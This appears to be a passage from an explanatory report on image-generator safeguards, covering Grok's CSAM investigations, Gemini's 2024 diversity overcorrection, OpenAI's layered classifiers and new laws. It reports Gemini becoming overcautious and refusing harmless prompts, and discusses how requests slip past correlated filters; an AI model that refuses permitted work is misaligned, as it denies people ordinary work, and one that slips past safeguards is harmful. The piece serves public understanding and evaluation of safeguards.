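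Oregon also cites a rise in reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The rise fits the state's account but is weak evidence on its own, because the reports cover all kinds of suspected exploitation, not only pictures made with Grok. A company that starts looking harder will also report more.

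No court has ruled on either state's claims. The company also faces more than a dozen lawsuits from individuals, and is suing at least two people it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM. The European Commission is investigating whether X complied with the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

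### Gemini's attempt to correct for bias

Grok's operator allowed too much, but Google had a different problem after its chatbot Gemini began generating pictures of people in February 2024. Researchers keep finding that image generators produce mostly white men when prompted for a doctor or a chief executive, and Google had tried to prevent this. Within three weeks, users were sharing Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943 and of American founding fathers who weren't white. Some also reported that Gemini refused to draw white people when asked. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

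Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Raghavan wrote that the tuning failed to account for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range, and that the model became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts.

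Raghavan didn't explain how the tuning worked. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, suggested two possibilities to the *Washington Post*. The software could have added hidden terms for different ethnicities to the user's prompt, or it could have generated more pictures than it needed and favoured those of people with darker skin. OpenAI was openly using the first technique with DALL-E 3 at the time.

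Either technique could easily fail on historical prompts. Suppose the software adds an ethnicity whenever a prompt mentions a person but no ethnicity. It would treat "a soldier" and "a German soldier in 1943" alike, even though the country and date in the second prompt greatly narrow who should appear. The designers had in effect chosen a varied mix of people as the reference for every prompt, which is reasonable for a person walking a dog but a poor choice for an army whose make-up historians know.

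The case shows that a company can override the skew of its training data in a product, and that a crude correction creates new errors. It doesn't show how common those errors were, because users shared the most absurd pictures they could get and Google didn't publish how many historical prompts went wrong or how many harmless prompts Gemini refused.

Google let paying subscribers generate people again from August 2024, with a new model, Imagen 3. It excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and all depictions of minors. If X had applied the ban on identifiable people to edited photographs, it would have ruled out most of the images that made Grok notorious. The later Gemini model that Balestri tested produced almost only white people when the prompt didn't mention race, so Google may have gone from too much diversity to too little. Google could have weakened its diversity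 correction, or the newer model might respond to it differently.

### What companies report about their safeguards

Companies describe their own safeguards in system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and how the developer tested them. OpenAI published one for image generation in March 2025, as an addendum to the system card for its model GPT-4o. It describes three layers:

1. The chat model reads the request and can refuse to start the image generator.
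2. Classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded picture, and can block the request before generation.
3. Further classifiers, including one for CSAM, check the finished picture, together with a model that reasons about whether it breaks OpenAI's rules.

According to its 2024 report on Imagen 3, Google also removes unsafe and violent images from the training data and adds an invisible watermark to each finished picture to identify it as AI-generated.

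Several imperfect layers can work well together. If the first stops 80% of harmful requests and the next two each stop 70% of what reaches them, only 1.8% get through. This assumes that the later layers work as well on requests that earlier layers missed as on other harmful requests. In practice, more may get through, because a request that gets past one classifier may well get past the next, especially if both depend on similar models. Wrong refusals also add up. If each layer blocks 2% of harmless requests, the three together block almost 6%.

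OpenAI therefore reported two scores for the complete system: how often it avoided an unsafe picture, and how often it avoided refusing an acceptable request. Some of the test prompts came from outside testers whom OpenAI had hired to look for failures. A score on such prompts, like a score on I2P, doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

Outsiders can check some of this by entering a few hundred harmless prompts and counting the refusals, or by testing whether a product still refuses requests that its maker says it blocks. They can't repeat the company's own test without its prompts, and they can't switch off one layer to measure the others or see how many real requests each layer stops. OpenAI's public moderation service provides some evidence. It missed most of the sexual images in the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, but OpenAI may well use stricter settings or different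 classifiers in its own products. The same limits apply to checking SpaceX Super Intelligence's statement that its classifiers screen every prompt and picture, and that statement gives no error rates.

### Legal duties since 2025

Several new rules bear directly on image generators or on the sites that spread their pictures.

- In the European Union, a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or CSAM took effect on 2 December 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).
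- From the same date, providers of generative AI systems already on the EU market before August 2026 must mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains.
- In the United States, the Take It Down Act, enforceable since May 2026, requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.
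- In Britain, the regulator Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

The European ban also covers general-purpose generators. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not put an AI system on the market without adequate technical safeguards against creating such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

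In images of adults, the ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of the person in "sexually explicit activities". A picture that puts a stranger in a bikini may show neither, so much of what the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted could fall outside the ban, depending on how regulators and courts interpret those terms.

It is also hard to judge whether safeguards against CSAM are adequate, because in many countries a tester who gets past them commits a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal exception that would let approved AI developers and child protection organisations test whether a model can generate such images.
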